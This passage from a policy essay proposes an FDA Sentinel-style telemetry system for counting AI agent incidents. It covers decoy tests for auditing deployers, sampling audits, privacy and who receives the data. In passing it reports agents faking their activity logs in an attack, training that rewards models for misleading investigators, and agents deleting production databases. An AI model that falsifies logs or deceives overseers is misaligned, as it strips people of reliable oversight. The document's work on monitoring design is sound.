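Sentinel, the monitoring system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), avoids collecting most of the records it uses. Insurers and healthcare organisations, called data partners, keep their patients' records on their own computers and convert them into a common format. When the FDA has a question about a medicine, it reaches them in six steps, which the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016) sets out:

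1. A user writes the question as a computer program and submits it.
2. The data partners retrieve the program.
3. Each partner reviews it and runs it on its own records.
4. The partner reviews the results.
5. The partner returns them over a secure network.
6. The coordinating centre adds up the results from all the partners.

By April 2024, the partners held data linked to 371 million patient identifiers, including 128.7 million people enrolled at the time. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, the centre usually doesn't tell the FDA which partner supplied which figures. Partners send summaries unless a question needs information about individual patients. They remove names and other direct identifiers from that information before sending it.

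Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) gives several examples of decisions that used Sentinel's results. In one, the FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart medicine. It then used Sentinel to find out how many children took such medicines, why, and how often the same thing happened. These results, with evidence from poison centres and other sources, led the FDA to add a warning to the labels of the whole class of medicines.

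The results can also support relaxing a rule. Patients taking clozapine, a schizophrenia medicine, had to have regular blood tests, and a programme required documentation of the results. In 2025, the FDA ended that programme after a review that used Sentinel data on blood testing and side effects. Totals were not enough for this review either, so researchers also examined some patients' medical records.

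Sentinel has been less productive at finding unsuspected risks. Since 2022, the FDA has regularly used it to search for unexpected side effects of widely used medicines. By the end of 2024, only two of these searches had produced alerts that entered the FDA's formal process for new safety signals, and the FDA closed both at an early stage. The medicines may have been safe, and earlier trials may already have found their main side effects. Still, these results suggest that a similar system for agents would be better at measuring known faults than at discovering new ones.

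A regulator could send AI deployers a program that counted the sessions in which an agent could write to a production database, and how many of them ended in an unwanted deletion. But deployers have no standard codes for an agent's mistakes like the billing codes insurers use for treatments. An insurer's total hides individual patients among millions of others, whereas a deployer's total describes the deployer itself, so a company that reported one deletion would be admitting to an incident. An AI version would therefore also need secret sharing or added noise to protect deployers' privacy.

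### The company that looks hardest

Suppose two vendors' agents each cause 10 incidents per million sessions. One vendor's customers detect 90% of them and the other's detect 30%, so they report 9 and 3 per million. Ranking vendors by reported incidents would make the one with more careful customers look three times as dangerous. Common definitions would help companies agree on what to count, but companies would still differ in how hard they look for incidents.

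An independent auditor could measure the difference by planting test events. The auditor would place decoy folders on the systems of deployers that had agreed to take part, and later delete some of them in a way that looked like an agent's mistake. The auditor would then check whether the detector flagged each deletion, whether staff confirmed it, and whether it reached the published total, and would finally subtract the tests from that total.

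If the second group reported 30 out of 100 planted deletions, dividing its 3 reported incidents per million by 30% would give the true rate of 10. With only 100 tests, the uncertainty in the 30% alone would put the estimate anywhere from about 8 to 14, which is still much better than the uncorrected 3.

The main risk is that companies learn to recognise the tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A deployer could similarly watch the decoy folders more closely than its real ones. Auditors would have to vary the tests and make them resemble ordinary work, and they could still test only for failures they had thought of.

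### False reports and broken pipelines

A company can also leave the worst part out of an otherwise accurate report. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), the company's report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the dragging the same day but never corrected the report. It later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

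The video made it possible to prove the omission. A monthly count comes with no such evidence, so deployers would have to keep the underlying logs long enough for an auditor to check them.

Some missing reports may come from faulty software or poor procedures. In 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed some crash reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports with possible delays. NHTSA asked Tesla when it first learned of each crash, which system outages had affected its reporting, and how it had changed the software that searches for reportable incidents. It also asked for any customer claims about qualifying crashes that Tesla had not reported. The letter does not conclude that Tesla broke the rules. An auditor could ask an agent vendor nearly the same questions.

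Audits of samples work well only if the auditor samples the right records. In the earlier example, an auditor who read 10,000 of the 3 million sessions at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding any of the 12 incidents. The auditor should recheck flags that deployers dismissed as false alarms. Suppose deployers dismissed the 300 false alarms and also, wrongly, 5 of the 11 real incidents that the detector flagged. Rechecking 50 of those 305 flags would give a 59% chance of finding at least one hidden incident, and rechecking 150 would raise it to 97%. The auditor could read the logs on the deployers' premises and take away only the verdicts.

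Attestation could prove which program had calculated the counts, but not that the deployer had given it every session. Comparing the reported number of sessions with the model vendor's billing records would help, because a deployer that reported far fewer than its bill implied would need to explain the difference.

Companies also need a reason to report honestly. If insurers or regulators penalised high counts, the easiest response would be to look less carefully. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to submit. A safe harbour like the one described earlier could cover the counts a company reports, as long as the law punished concealment severely.

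### Agents that misreport, and agents that report nothing

An agent's own account of its behaviour is weak evidence. Matias and Zhang point out that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. In the attack on Hugging Face described earlier, agents faked parts of their activity logs. A model's account can also be wrong without any deception. When an Asimov Addendum writer asked ChatGPT for statistics about their own use, it gave 24 active days, but their exported data showed 29. Most of the other statistics also differed, probably because the model could not see the real records.

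The program around the agent should therefore keep the log where the agent cannot change it. Comparing that log with the cloud host's limited records could also help reveal tampering.

Stein and colleagues expect data collection at scale to be difficult when companies run open-weight models on their own computers, because the hosts would be small and scattered. Makers of the software that runs agents could include a voluntary counting feature, and tool providers could count the failures they see. But someone using an agent for an attack would switch the feature off. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Telemetry from cooperative deployers would contain no sign of such a worm until it reached their systems.

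### Surveillance and theft

A system built to monitor agents could gradually become one that monitors people. Asimov Addendum shows that exported timestamps alone are enough to work out the number of active days, the usual session length and the number of messages per day. An employer might use the same data to judge how hard its developers work, and a government might want to know who was asking an agent about a sensitive subject.

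The best protection is to collect no data about individual users and to limit what the recipient can ask. Sentinel publishes the results of its routine analyses, so outsiders can see how the FDA uses the system. Its rules also require each partner's permission before anyone reuses data for a different Sentinel activity. However, for Sentinel's public health purposes, the FDA has unlimited rights to data that the work first generated and that the operations centre holds. An AI scheme would need its limits written into law, because a later government could replace limits set only by policy.

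Keeping the detailed records with deployers would also leave less for an attacker to steal. The central body would still hold totals, its list of participants and the programs it sends out. Those programs would be an attractive target, because an attacker who altered one could use it to collect confidential data from thousands of deployers. Each program should carry a digital signature so that deployers can check where it came from before running it.

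### Who should receive the data

| Recipient | Access | Trust | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can often compel companies to provide data | Companies may fear penalties | Can investigate and, under some laws, fine companies or order changes |
| Independent body | Depends on agreements or a law | Probably the highest, if its funding is secure | Can publish findings and warn companies |
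| Industry group | Good among members, poor elsewhere | Members may trust it more than the public does | Can spread warnings quickly but rarely force a fix |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would be a natural place for model vendors to exchange warnings. It would be a poor choice as the only recipient of shared telemetry, because its members would be judging faults in their own products, and most deployers, cloud hosts and makers of agent software are not members. Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

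NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, can demand reports and impose penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Companies therefore respond to its requests, but the threat of penalties might also make them want to disclose as little as possible.

An arrangement like Sentinel's seems the most promising. An independent body would send questions to the companies and combine their answers, and the regulator would receive totals without company names. The law should also set thresholds in advance, such as a doubling of near misses after an update. When a threshold is reached, the body would have to alert the regulator, and the regulator would have to respond. Without these duties, the body could become like ASIAS, which had access to data on the close encounters near Washington but did not actively monitor them.

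The vendor should hear about a fault at the same time as the regulator, because the vendor can usually fix the agent fastest. As Hennis explains, EU law will similarly require deployers, from December 2027, to report any serious incident they identify involving a high-risk system to the provider first and then to the authorities.

### Which jobs telemetry could do

| Oversight task | How useful telemetry would be | What else it would need |
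|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a fix worked | Very useful, if counts include the version and the number of sessions | Tests that reproduce the fault |
| Finding how many deployers use an unsafe tool | Very useful | Up-to-date inventories |
| Noticing more failures after an update | Useful for near misses, slow for rare incidents | The same detector before and after |
| Comparing vendors | Misleading on its own | Planted tests and similar kinds of work |
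| Discovering a new kind of failure | Limited | Staff reports and people reading sessions |
| Explaining a serious incident | Very limited | A named report, full logs and interviews |
| Catching deliberate misuse or concealment | Very limited | Inspections, whistleblowers and reports from victims |
| Deciding on a penalty | Only as a reason to investigate | Evidence that a company can challenge |

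These methods would work best together. A monthly count would not have explained how one access key at PocketOS came to control both the database and its backups. But the founder, who publicised the case, could not know how many other companies had given an agent a key like that. An independent body could have asked every participating deployer within days whether it had done so. If 400 had said yes, a regulator would have had good reason to ask the cloud hosts why they still allowed a single command to delete a database and all its backups.
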